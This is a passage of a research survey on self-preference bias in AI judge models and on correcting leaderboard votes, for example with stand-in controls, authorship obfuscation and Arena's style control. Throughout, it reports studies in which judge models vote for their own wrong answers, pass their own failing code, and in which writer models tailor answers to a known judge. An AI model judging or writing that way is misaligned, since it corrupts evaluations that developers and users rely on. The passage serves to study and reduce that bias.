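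Another mechanism for self-recognition may work only while a model is writing. G. and Lindsey inserted the opening words of an answer and asked Llama 3.1 70B whether someone had done so. The model could often tell, apparently by comparing the words with what it had been about to write. When the researchers altered its stored representation of the question, its report changed too. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that such a check on earlier intentions could explain self-recognition. But a judge that reads an old answer in a new conversation has no earlier intention to check, so it could only compare the answer with what it would write now.

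### Naming a rival

When models rank each other's answers, a judge could also recognise a competitor's answer. Choi, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* with nine models from five families: GPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral. The models read answers to prompts on mathematics, coding, summarising, conversation, politics and ethics, then chose the author's family from a list.

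Many models correctly identified more than 90% of their own family's texts, but a model that always named its own family would identify all of them. The F1 score, which also falls when a model attributes other families' texts to its own, was only 0.37 for GPT models identifying GPT on mathematics. Always answering "GPT" would score about 0.36 if all nine models contributed the same number of texts, so this result is weak evidence of recognition.

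Models were worse at recognising answers from other families, although they did better with GPT than with the rest. Accuracy was 34% for models released before the judge's training cutoff and 15% for newer ones, plausibly because the judge had seen the older models' writing during training. Wording and reasoning helped most with GPT, while Claude's views on politics and ethics were relatively revealing.

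In both this test and the later one by Desai and colleagues, models had to name the author, whereas in ordinary judging they only have to say which answer is better. A model that can name an author when asked may not do so unprompted when judging. Neither study tested whether recognising a rival's answer changed the verdict on it.

Models can also tailor their answers to a judge whose identity they know. Choi, Li and colleagues had models write one answer knowing which model would judge it and another without knowing. In most combinations of writer and judge, the judge more often preferred the answer written for it. DeepSeek was an exception. When it knew it would judge its own answers, they won only 0.63 times as often as they lost. Hiding the judge's name from the models being judged is therefore a sensible precaution.

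### Names and labels in peer ranking and debate

Labels can sway a judge even when the two answers are about equally good. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), five judges compared two summaries by the same language model, one of which was labelled as the work of an older kind of machine-learning system. Compared with blind judging, the labels shifted 29% to 51% of the judges' probability towards the verdict that the labels favoured.

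The names of real companies had a smaller effect in a recent test. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) asked three models to score documents from 0 to 10 and changed only the filename, for example to "Document_from_Claude". One experiment used four documents Popov wrote, and another used 90 texts by AI models. The table shows the average effects in points.

| Judge | Own name instead of a rival's, on Popov's texts | Own name instead of a rival's, on its own texts | Extra score for its own texts, without a name |
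|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.04 | +0.02 | +0.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.10 | +0.02 | −0.28 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | +0.05 | +0.16 | +0.55 |

The values in the first two columns are much smaller than the swings that Saraf and colleagues found when models chose the best of three blog posts. But an average can be small even when the effects on single documents are large. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored one of Popov's texts 0.75 points higher under Claude's name than under a rival's, and another 0.56 points lower.

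In the last column, something in the text itself mattered more than the name. It could be recognition, familiar wording or a standard of good writing that the judge also follows when it writes. Popov didn't ask the models who had written the texts. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) likewise found that some capable judges favour their own answers over equally good ones, but didn't test whether the judges recognise their own answers.

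Labels can also make a model trust its own answer less. In a debate, several models answer a question, read each other's answers and then answer again. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, used copies of one model and looked at cases where two copies disagreed. They measured

Gap = share who switch to the other's answer − share who keep their own.

Because the copies are identical, neither answer should be better on average, and the gap should be close to zero. When labels showed which answer was the model's own, Qwen2.5 32B had a gap of 0.608 on a broad multiple-choice exam. Without labels the gap was 0.024, so the labels accounted for nearly all of the 0.608 gap. Most of the models deferred to the other copy, whereas the judges in Chae and colleagues' experiment gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own.

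Removing the labels worked well here partly because copies of the same model write in a similar style. In a debate between different models, an answer's style might still reveal which model wrote it.

### Preference leakage

A judge may also favour a model that was trained on the judge's writing. Developers often have a strong model write examples for training a smaller one, and the same strong model, or a related one, may later judge the result. *Preference Leakage* (2025) examined cases where the judge and the model that wrote the examples were the same, where one was developed from the other, and where both belonged to the same family. Across several benchmarks, judges favoured the models trained on examples from these related sources.

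Hiding the student model's name doesn't stop a judge from favouring a student trained on the judge's answers, because that training can pass on their style, as in Sun and colleagues' Qwen experiment. The judge may also favour the student's answers without recognising the style, because they are easy for it to predict or because the two models have similar standards for what a good answer contains.

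Moonshot's Kimi K3 would make a useful test case because its style resembles Claude's. A Claude judge might favour it for that reason, but this is conjecture. The resemblance could also count against it, since Claude Sonnet 5.5 marked down its own company's texts in Popov's experiment.

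## How much judge models favour their own answers

A judge model that usually chooses its own answers may be biased, or its answers may be better. Chae and colleagues report that when models rated each other's selections of story elements, Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points higher than other models' on a seven-point scale. But nearly every judge rated Kimi's selections among the best, and models whose selections the other judges rated poorly tended to give themselves low scores too. Kimi's high scores for itself may therefore reflect quality rather than bias.

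Quality is easier to check on tasks with a right answer. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) had eleven judges compare their own answers with those of seven other models in mathematics, general knowledge and programming. Judges that were better at a task voted for themselves more often, and those votes were mostly justified. When only one of the two mathematics answers was correct, 97% of Qwen2.5 72B's votes for its own answer were right.

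When its own answer was the wrong one, Qwen2.5 72B still chose it 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% in general knowledge. This could be favouritism, but it could also come from the difficulty of the questions. Models tend to get hard questions wrong, and a judge that can't solve a problem may also be bad at telling which solution is right. If it makes the same mistake in judging as it did in answering, it will choose any answer that contains that mistake, whichever model wrote it.

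### Unearned votes and withheld votes

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tried to separate favouritism from bad judging. They define bias as how often a judge votes for its own answer minus how often that answer is really the better one. This difference has two parts:

Bias = (1 − Acc) × ILSP − Acc × (1 − LSP).

Acc is the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer is better. Illegitimate self-preference (ILSP) is the average probability that the judge votes for its own answer when that answer is worse. Legitimate self-preference (LSP) is the same probability when its answer is better. So the first part counts votes the judge gives its own answer when that answer is worse, and the second counts votes it gives the other model when its own answer is better.

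Suppose that Acc is 0.6, ILSP is 0.4 and LSP is 0.9. In 100 comparisons, the judge wrote the better answer 60 times and votes for 54 of those answers. It also votes for 16 of its 40 worse answers. That makes 70 votes for itself when it deserved 60:

Bias = 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.16 − 0.06 = 0.10.

The two parts can cancel each other out. If LSP were 0.73, the bias would be almost zero, even though the judge would still vote for 40% of its worse answers. Roytburg and colleagues therefore focus on ILSP.

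A high ILSP doesn't prove favouritism either. A judge that voted at random would pick its own answer half the time, whether or not it was better. If it had written the better answer in only 30% of the comparisons, the formula would give it a bias of 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.20, even though it had no preference for its own answers.

### Swapping in another model's wrong answer

To find out how much of ILSP is favouritism, Roytburg and colleagues take a question that the judge got wrong and its opponent got right, and record the probability that the judge votes for its own answer. Then they replace the judge's answer with one from another model that also got the question wrong, and have the judge choose between that and the same opponent's answer. If several models qualify, they average the results over all of them. They show each pair in both orders so that any tendency to pick the first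 answer doesn't distort the result.

The judge's own text is missing from the second comparison, so a vote for the wrong answer there must have some other cause. The amount left to explain is

Surplus = P(vote for its own wrong answer) − P(vote for the stand-in's wrong answer),

averaged over the questions. If a judge votes for its own wrong answers 45% of the time and for the stand-ins' 40% of the time, only 5 percentage points could be favouritism. For tasks without a right answer, other language models decide which answer is worse.

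The team applied this control to reproductions of four earlier studies, with nine datasets and 16 models. These were Panickssery and colleagues' work on news summaries, Mahbub and Feng's rewriting experiments, the study by Chen and colleagues, and *Beyond the Surface* (2025), which had measured bias as the gap between a judge's scores for its own answers and an independent "gold" judgment of their quality.

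The table shows some of the results. The first two columns of figures give the average probability, in percent, that the judge voted for the worse answer. The stand-in figures were calculated by subtraction from the published ones.

| Judge | Task | Its own worse answer | Stand-in's worse answer | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | General knowledge | 65.4 | 42.1 | 23.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Open-ended requests | 43.5 | 20.6 | 22.9 |
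| Qwen2.5 72B | Mathematics | 54.1 | 34.1 | 20.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Reading comprehension | 35.3 | 28.8 | 6.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Mathematics | 21.4 | 25.2 | −3.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Reading comprehension | 30.0 | 36.5 | −6.5 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries (CNN/Daily Mail) | 49.2 | 67.0 | −17.8 |

Before the control, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 4 Scout both seemed to favour their own answers, with scores eight points apart. With the control applied, Gemma's score fell by less than half and Llama's by more than four-fifths. Qwen2.5 7B voted for its own answer 30% of the time when that answer was the worse one, but it voted for other models' worse answers even more often.

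The paper's abstract and introduction describe its headline figure, 89.6%, differently. The abstract seems to attach it to the findings that remain statistically significant, while the introduction says that judges' uncertainty accounts for 89.6% of measured self-preference. The results support the introduction, because the control reduced measured self-preference by an average of 89.6% across the 50 combinations of judge and task that exclude news summaries. In these combinations, the judges' average probability of voting for their own worse answers was 39%, of which 4.8 percentage points were surplus.

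The average is a poor guide to any one judge because it mixes large surpluses with negative ones. Of the 54 combinations, 28 still had a statistically significant surplus and 21 had a surplus of zero or less. Among the Qwen2.5 models, the surplus in general knowledge rises with size, from 2.8 points for the smallest model tested to 10.3, 12.9, 17.1 and 19.3 for the larger ones. But stronger models make fewer mistakes to test, and the 20-point surplus of Qwen2.5 72B in mathematics is based on only 20 wrong answers.

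The most surprising result came from the news summaries, where GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 voted for their own summaries 18 to 23 points less often than for the stand-ins' when those summaries were worse than the opponent's. Panickssery and colleagues had linked self-preference to self-recognition on these same tasks. The stand-ins for GPT-4 included DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which are newer and may have written better summaries than GPT-4, even where both lost to the opponent's. If so, the negative surplus partly reflects this difference in quality.

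### How well the stand-ins match

Two answers that lose to the same opponent can differ in quality. Roytburg and colleagues checked whether the stand-ins were about as capable as the judges, and found a correlation of 0.85 between a judge's win rate and the average win rate of its stand-ins. Leaving out stand-ins from the judge's own family hardly changed the results.

A stricter version of the control used only stand-ins that had given the same wrong final answer as the judge, so the judge couldn't prefer its own answer just because it agreed with the conclusion. Most surpluses kept their direction, but some changed a lot in size. Averaged over three tasks, the surplus fell from 13 to 8 points for Qwen2.5 72B and rose from 4 to 13 for Llama 3.3 70B. The control is therefore better at showing whether a judge has a surplus than at measuring its exact size.

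The researchers also offer a weaker argument against favouritism. Judges were about as uncertain about their own wrong answers as about the stand-ins'. But uncertainty was measured with Shannon entropy, which is the same for a probability of 30% as for 70%. A judge could vote for its own wrong answers 70% of the time and for the stand-ins' 30% of the time, and its entropy would be the same for both.

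### Keeping the answer and changing the judge

Another way to control for quality is to show the same answers to different judges. If a Qwen judge picks Qwen's answers more often than other judges do, the difference can't come from the answers. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) did this with four families of open models. Each judge compared answers from all four families, including its own, but never text it had written itself. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that each family's answers won. A comparison counts as half a win if the judge's choice changed with the order of the answers.

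| Family | Judged by its own family | Judged by the other three | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3 | 45.9 | 8.4 |
| Qwen2.5 | 62.0 | 54.4 | 7.6 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7 | 42.1 | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2 | 50.9 | 3.4 |

The Qwen and Yi judges each gave their own family's answers 7.6 points more of the vote than the other judges did. Comparing each judge's votes for its own family with its votes for other families would have been misleading, because the judges together liked Qwen's answers best and Yi's least. That comparison would suggest a bias of 16 points for the Qwen judge, which gave Qwen's answers 62.0% of the votes and other families' answers an average of 46.0%, and no bias for the Yi judge, whose figures were 49.7% and 50.1%.

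The average surplus was 6.7 points, and it doesn't seem to come from differences in quality that the judges missed. Two human annotators had agreed on a verdict for 248 pairs, and adding those verdicts to the statistical model left the family effect almost unchanged.

The judges reversed their choice in 55% of pairs when the order of the answers changed. These pairs add nothing to the surplus, so it probably understates the effect. In the remaining pairs the surplus was 21 points, but Awuni and colleagues warn against treating that as the true figure, because some judges contributed far more of those pairs than others.

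Familiar wording may explain much of the surplus. On average, the judges gave tokens in their own family's answers about twice the probability they gave tokens in other families' answers. When the researchers controlled for this, the family effect shrank by 61%. Something else could make the answers both easier to predict and more appealing to the judge, so the 61% doesn't show how much of the effect familiarity caused. Still, judges favoured text written by closely related models, even though they hadn't written it or seen it before.

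### Cover letters from eleven models

In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had eleven models each write a cover letter for each of 50 candidates in each of ten jobs. Nine of these models then scored the applications from 1 to 10, once from the letter alone and once from the letter and CV together.

The evaluators largely agreed on which models wrote the best letters. For the same candidate, the average rank correlation between two evaluators' orderings of the writers was 0.63. Gemini 3.5 Flash's letters scored 0.45 points above the average letter for the same candidate, and Llama 3.1 8B's scored 0.53 below. An evaluator whose letters score highly with other evaluators will also give itself high scores, even if it doesn't favour its own work.

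When the CV was included, the evaluators' agreement about writers fell to 0.27. They still agreed closely about the candidates, but now based their scores mostly on the CV. The largest average advantage for any writer fell from 0.45 points to 0.12, which made self-preference stand out more. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored applications with its own letters 0.22 points above its average for the same candidate. The difference was 0.19 for GPT-5-mini, 0.14 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and almost exactly zero for Claude Haiku 4.5.

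These figures include the letters' general appeal. The published averages imply that the other eight evaluators also scored DeepSeek's letters about 0.09 points above average, GPT-5-mini's about 0.11 and Gemini's about 0.12. Subtracting these amounts leaves a surplus of roughly 0.13 points for DeepSeek, 0.08 for GPT-5-mini and 0.02 for Gemini. By comparison, well-matched candidates scored 2.12 points more on average than less well-matched ones.

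Pagan and colleagues also found that measurable features, such as similarity to the job advertisement and ease of reading, explained the scores almost as well as the writer's name did. They conclude that there is little sign of a hidden "writer fingerprint". This fits the idea that evaluators react to style rather than authorship. But the analysis pools all nine evaluators, so it tests whether a writer's letters score better in general and would mostly miss an evaluator that favoured only its own letters.

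### Choosing between equally good answers

When two answers are equally good, a fair judge should choose its own no more than half the time. Yang and colleagues looked for such pairs among 20 models' answers to 100 everyday requests. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer out of ten, and the researchers treated answers within a quarter of a point of each other as equal. On a deliberately difficult sample, this method agreed with human experts' groupings 79.8% of the time.

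Each judge saw its own answer next to an equal one in both orders, and the researchers counted only the pairs in which it chose itself both times. From this they subtracted a baseline from pairs that didn't include the judge's answer:

Surplus = share of pairs in which it chose its own answer twice − share in which it chose a designated other answer twice.

LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, had the largest surplus. It chose its own answer twice in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%, a difference of 30.7 points. DeepSeek-V3.2 had a surplus of 22.6 points and Gemma 3 27B had 15.2. At the other end, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer twice in 19.3% of pairs, against a baseline of 42.2%, a difference of −22.9 points. Of the 20 judges, eight significantly favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three did neither.

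Some of the 20 judges were inaccurate. Kimi K2 Thinking picked the better answer only 51% of the time when the scores were at least 2.5 points apart, so its verdicts on equal answers mean little. Judges that reliably picked the better answer were often still biased. Of the 13 that did so at least 80% of the time, six favoured their own answers by more than 8 points and four favoured other models' answers by more than 8.

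The baseline can't remove a judge's general taste in style or length, although Yang and colleagues believe it does. The designated answer could equally well be either of the two, so a judge that prefers long answers will pick it no more often than a judge that prefers short ones. If a judge that prefers long answers also writes them, it will often choose its own and appear to favour itself. The baseline does correct for judges that change their verdict when the order of the answers changes. To correct for taste as well, one could check whether the other judges also preferred LongCat's answers in the same pairs, as Awuni and colleagues did for the four families.

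### Passing one's own failures

Judges can overrate their own work even when the criteria are objective. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked judges whether answers met requirements that a program could check, such as "no commas" or passing a particular software test. They looked at answers that had failed and calculated

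Ratio = (how often the judge passes its own failures) / (how often it passes unrelated models' failures).

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On the software tests, the ratio was 20.2 for GPT-5, 6.0 for OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss-120b, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.0 for Gemma 3 27B. Ratios were much lower on the simple instructions, where only two of the twelve judges had ratios significantly above 1.

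GPT-5's ratio of 20 is less alarming than it sounds, partly because its denominator is small. GPT-5's verdicts on the software tests were correct 97% of the time, so it rarely passed another model's failure. It also writes good code, so the tests it fails are probably harder than those that weaker models fail, and its mistakes are harder to spot. Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference remains after they control for difficulty, but the ratio of 20 doesn't include that adjustment.

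In tests of open models on simple instructions, self-preference was considerably stronger when the judge compared two answers than when it checked one answer against a checklist, possibly because seeing both answers side by side makes it easier for the judge to recognise its own. A judge model's vote in a pairwise comparison is therefore more suspect than a score it gives to a single answer.

### Attempts to reduce it

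Chen and colleagues found that judges voted for their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned step by step before the verdict. The benefit is less clear after subtracting the votes for stand-ins. In Roytburg and colleagues' reproduction, the remaining surplus was smaller with reasoning for Llama 3.3 70B in general knowledge (9.7 points instead of 23.3) but larger for Qwen2.5 14B in mathematics (18.4 instead of −2.8). The tests with and without reasoning covered different numbers of questions, so the changes may not be due to reasoning alone. Yang and colleagues found that reasoning sometimes slightly increased self-preference.

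Yang and colleagues had more success when they had the judge choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The answer that won at least three of the five choices won the comparison. In four judges with a strong self-preference, this reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average without making them noticeably worse at spotting clearly better answers. Most of the improvement came from LongCat, whose self-preference fell by 69.9%. The average reduction for the other three was below 20%.

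Self-preference also fell when Pombal and colleagues took the majority verdict of five judges from different companies, and accuracy stayed the same or improved. Some remained because each judge still voted on its own answers. An evaluator could exclude those votes, but judges related to a model may also favour its answers, as the Gemma, Qwen, Yi and Llama judges did.

### Which judges show a surplus

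The larger Qwen2.5 models have the most consistent surplus. Qwen2.5 72B favoured its own wrong answers by 10 to 20 points in all three subjects Roytburg and colleagues tested. For most other judges, the surplus depends on the task. Llama 3.3 70B had a surplus of 23 points in general knowledge and −4 in mathematics, and in Yang and colleagues' equal pairs it chose its own answer 15 points less often than the baseline. Gemma 2 9B had a surplus of 23 points on open-ended requests and −6 in general knowledge.

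Among newer models, LongCat and DeepSeek-V3.2 had surpluses of more than 20 points in the equal pairs, though an unknown part of that is taste. An earlier version of DeepSeek-V3 was close to neutral. Except in the software tests, Claude models mostly showed no surplus or a negative one, which is consistent with the low scores Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave its own texts in Popov's experiment.

The surplus is probably around 5 to 7 percentage points for an average judge. The lower figure comes from judges assessing their own wrong answers, and the higher one from judges assessing answers from related models. The methods differ too much to compare the figures closely, but the higher one shows that a judge can favour familiar text it didn't write. Both figures come from open models released in 2025 or earlier. For the strongest models of late 2026, an evaluator would have to measure the surplus again,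 on the same kind of task the judge will assess.

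## Rewriting answers and adjusting votes

An evaluator who suspects that raters recognise the models can rewrite the answers before the vote so that they reveal less about which model wrote them. After the vote, the evaluator can estimate how much some feature of the answers influenced the votes and remove that effect from the scores. Researchers have tested rewriting mostly on judge models, while Arena adjusts human votes.

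### Replacing two words

Authorship obfuscation means rewriting an answer to make its author harder to recognise, while keeping the answer's meaning. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2026) tested whether this stops judge models from favouring their own answers. The five judges were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3. Each judge answered 2,086 multiple-choice questions from QuALITY, a reading test with passages of about 4,200 words, and briefly explained each choice.

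The models then judged pairs of these answers while able to see the passage. Mahbub and Feng kept only the pairs with exactly one correct answer, so every verdict was either right or wrong. They showed each pair in both orders and dropped verdicts that changed with the order. The stronger judges overrated their own answers. DeepSeek-V3's answers were correct in 66% of their comparisons, but DeepSeek-V3 picked them in 73%.

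In a separate prompt, the researchers asked each judge which answer it had written. In the harmful cases, where the judge's own answer was the wrong one, the correlation between identifying an answer as its own and voting for it was 0.63. This is consistent with judges favouring answers they recognise, but a judge that responded to both questions by picking the answer it believes is correct would produce the same correlation.

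To test whether recognition was the cause, Mahbub and Feng made it harder. They had Llama 3.3 70B, which was not one of the judges, replace two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms and leave the other answer unchanged. The judges became worse at identifying their own answers and voted for their own wrong answers less often. The effect on recognition was larger in the stronger models.

The researchers give exact figures for four more judges. The first two columns of figures show how often the judge correctly voted for its rival in the harmful cases, and the last two show how often it identified its own answer, all in percent.

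| Judge | Correct votes, original | Correct votes, two words replaced | Own answer identified, original | Own answer identified, two words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8 | 33.5 | 8.3 | 7.1 |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8 | 32.2 | 67.0 | 65.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 28.3 | 31.4 | 76.2 | 72.9 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6 | 63.9 | 46.2 | 42.8 |

All four models improved, but three of them still chose their own wrong answer about two-thirds of the time. Mistral Small improved the most, but it had rarely identified its own answers, so its gain is hard to attribute to lost self-recognition.

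### Whether the new words made the answers worse

A judge might also prefer its own answer less because the synonyms made it worse. To test this, Mahbub and Feng gave the same original and altered answers to judges that had not written them. The judges' preferences changed much less than when the answers were their own. The preferences of OpenAI's o3, which the researchers used as a substitute for human judgement, also changed very little. Thirty hired annotators compared 500 answers before and after the change, with five people judging each answer, and showed no significant preference for either version. These checks make it unlikely that lower quality explains most of the effect.

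For any obfuscation method, it is useful to compare how rewriting affects a judge's verdicts on its own answers and on other models' answers. If both change equally, the rewriting probably changed the quality of the text. If mainly the verdicts on the judge's own answers change, it probably removed something familiar to the judge.

A judge can also do better in the harmful cases just by voting for itself less often, but it will then reject some of its own answers that are right. When Mahbub and Feng included the cases in which the judge's own answer was right, overall accuracy rose for six of the nine judges. The largest gain was 5.4 percentage points, for Llama 3.1 8B. DeepSeek-V3, the judge that had overrated itself, lost 2.8 points.

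Mahbub and Feng changed only the judge's answer. An evaluator ranking many models would more naturally alter both answers in every pair, which they note they haven't tested.

### When the judge paraphrases its rival

Mahbub and Feng also tested whether removing every difference in style would help more than changing two words. They had each judge paraphrase its rival's answer so that both answers sounded like the judge. Instead, the judges identified their own answers more often and voted for their own wrong answers more often.

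Their explanation is that the judge now had only the content to go on, so it could pick the answer it agreed with whether it was asked which one it had written or which was better. Rewriting that keeps the meaning cannot remove this cue. Roytburg and colleagues' control, in which another model's wrong answer replaces the judge's, likewise suggests that much apparent self-preference on these reading questions comes from the judge's mistaken belief about which answer is right.

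To test whether style or belief mattered more, Mahbub and Feng swapped the explanations, pairing the judge's wrong choice with an explanation by its rival and the rival's correct choice with one by the judge. The three stronger judges moved towards the correct choice, and the two weaker ones moved away from it. The researchers conclude that the stronger judges favoured their own writing even when it contradicted their earlier choice.

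The quality of the explanations could account for the same pattern. A strong model probably writes more convincing explanations than its average rival, which would draw any reader toward the correct choice, while a weak model probably writes less convincing ones, which would draw readers toward the wrong choice. Showing the swapped pairs to judges that had written neither explanation would help separate these possibilities.

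### Restyled code

Code is a useful test because a program can check that a rewrite still does the same thing. Mahbub and Feng paired wrong programming answers by Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B with correct answers by six other models. Qwen3-Coder 480B rewrote the code in a different style, for example by replacing step-by-step instructions with a more compact form, and kept the comments. The researchers discarded the 2% of rewrites whose output differed from the original's.

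The judge's accuracy rose after the rewrite in eight of the twelve combinations of judge and rival and stayed the same in the other four. The judges identified their own code less often in seven combinations, equally often in three and more often in two. The samples were small, and a rise in accuracy didn't always come with a drop in self-identification. Against GPT-3.5, Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy rose from 23% to 55%, but it identified its own code about 14% of the time before and after the rewrite.

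### What rewriting costs

Replacing two words barely changes an answer, but it also hides very little about which model wrote it. Even after a full paraphrase, Sun and colleagues' classifier usually identified the right chatbot. To hide more, an evaluator has to remove more of the answer, including features that a rater may have good reason to like.

How much a rewrite loses depends on the request. Rewriting two plain paragraphs about a lease may remove little that the reader needs. In a joke or a cover letter, the wording is most of what the user asked for, and removing numbered steps can make instructions harder to follow. If one model rewrites all the answers, it helps models that write clumsily at the expense of those that write well. It may also correct a mistake or add one. The ranking would then be based on answers that users of those models never receive.

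The case for a common format is stronger when the rater is a judge model, because judge models can care about formatting far more than people do. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five judges pairs of answers with the same content, one with Markdown formatting and one in plain prose, and calculated

Formatting bias = share of votes for Markdown − share of votes for plain prose.

The bias was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.10 for GPT-4o. On a sample of 30 pairs, two human annotators chose the Markdown version 57% of the time on average. Every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Two annotators are too few for a precise comparison, but the gap is large. Soumik recommends putting answers into a common format before judging, although none of the nine strategies in the study did this.

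An evaluator could also publish one score for the original answers and another for plain versions. If a model's lead disappeared in the plain versions, the lead came from presentation or from recognition, though the two scores alone wouldn't show which. Nobody seems to have tested whether rewriting makes human voters worse at recognising models, and Mahbub and Feng's annotators compared only the answers' quality.

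### How Arena adjusts for style

Adjusting the votes afterwards avoids the drawbacks of rewriting, because voters still see what the models wrote. LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, the August 2024 post that introduced Arena's style control, reports how strongly the votes followed length, headers, bold text and lists. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang rescaled the relative differences between the answers in these features so that the four fitted coefficients were comparable.

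Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If the coefficients are per standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer would win about 56% of the time against an equally strong model, while an answer with one standard deviation more bold text would win 50.5%. Without length in the fit, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because long answers tend to contain more lists.

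The table shows how the adjustments changed some models' ranks in 2024. Models can share a rank. The last two columns cover only difficult prompts.

| Model | No adjustment | Length only | Formatting only | Both | Hard prompts, no adjustment | Hard prompts, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
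| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 | 4 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 | 5 | 13 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 | 14 | 7 |

Before the adjustment, GPT-4o mini, Grok-2 mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet shared sixth place. Afterwards, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to fourth, while GPT-4o mini fell to eleventh and Grok-2 mini to eighteenth. Claude 3 Opus gained more from adjusting for formatting than from adjusting for length. LMSYS also described Llama 3.1 405B as rising substantially, but it stayed sixth overall and rose only one place on hard prompts.

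Style control was the default view of Arena's text leaderboard on October 28, 2026, according to LLM Reference, a site that tracks benchmark results. But in August 2025 Arena switched its leaderboard for search-based answers back to the ordinary Bradley-Terry fit, without style control, because style affected votes differently there than in regular chat. A style coefficient estimated from one kind of comparison may therefore be wrong for another.

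The method also works for features other than style. Since May 2026, Arena has corrected for the left-hand answer's advantage in blind battles inserted into direct chats.

### Tone and emojis

In April 2025, Arena also began adjusting for emojis and tone. Gemini 2.0 Flash classified the chatbot's tone in each conversation on a five-level scale from very negative to very positive. With these features included, Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7, which had a more neutral style, rose.

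Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, though only 54% of the time. Arena suggests that some of these answers respond to requests such as "Roast me", where the user wants a harsh answer. The tone is then part of doing the task well, so adjusting for tone can remove credit the model earned.

Arena planned to add this adjustment to every leaderboard category. In October 2026, the default view was labeled only "style control", which doesn't show whether the control includes the tone features.

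### Why this does not restore blinding

Style control estimates a feature's average effect across all models, so it can miss voters' reactions to makers they recognise, which may help one model and hurt another. Suppose that lists help voters recognise two models, X and Y. Some voters like X's maker, so X wins 4 percentage points more often when it uses a list. Others dislike Y's maker, so Y wins 4 points less often when it uses one. If both models use lists equally often, the two effects cancel out and the coefficient for lists is about zero. Including lists in the fit therefore removes neither X's advantage nor Y's disadvantage.

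A separate coefficient for each model would pick up these opposite reactions, but also real differences in how well the models use lists. It still couldn't correct for habits that are the same in all of a model's answers.

The adjustment can also remove too much, because token counts don't show what the extra text contains. In one set of pairs, Soumik's experiment compared a short answer with a version about 2.8 times as long that added mostly filler. Llama 3.3 70B and the two Gemini judges tended to prefer the long version, GPT-4o was almost neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the short one. In another set, the shorter answer was a complete answer cut to about 40% of its length, and all five judges preferred the longer answer 88% to 100% of the time. A fit that adjusts only for length treats these two kinds of extra text alike.

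The possible error is large compared with the gaps between top models. If a model's answers were always one unit longer than its rivals' because they covered more of the question, style control with the 2024 coefficient would lower its score by 400 × 0.249 / ln 10 ≈ 43 points, more than the 34 points between first and fifteenth place in November 2026. The same deduction would be right if the extra length were padding.

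LMSYS planned randomised trials of length and formatting to deal with this problem. Such trials would measure how much voters like each feature when the content stays the same, but not whether voters react to recognising a model's maker.

### Panels of different judges

When the rater is a judge model, the evaluator can also change the judge. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) replaced one large judge with a panel of three smaller ones from different companies (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5). They compared the accuracy scores each judge gave various models with scores from human annotators. The differences had a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points for the panel and 6.1 for GPT-3.5 alone.

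On difficult prompts from Arena, the panel's ranking of the models also matched Arena's more closely than GPT-4's did, with a rank correlation of 0.78 compared with 0.67. GPT-4 ranked another version of GPT-4 second, although Arena's voters had ranked it fourth. Arena's ranking is an imperfect standard for this comparison, because its voters may also have recognised some of the models. The panel cost seven to eight times less than GPT-4.

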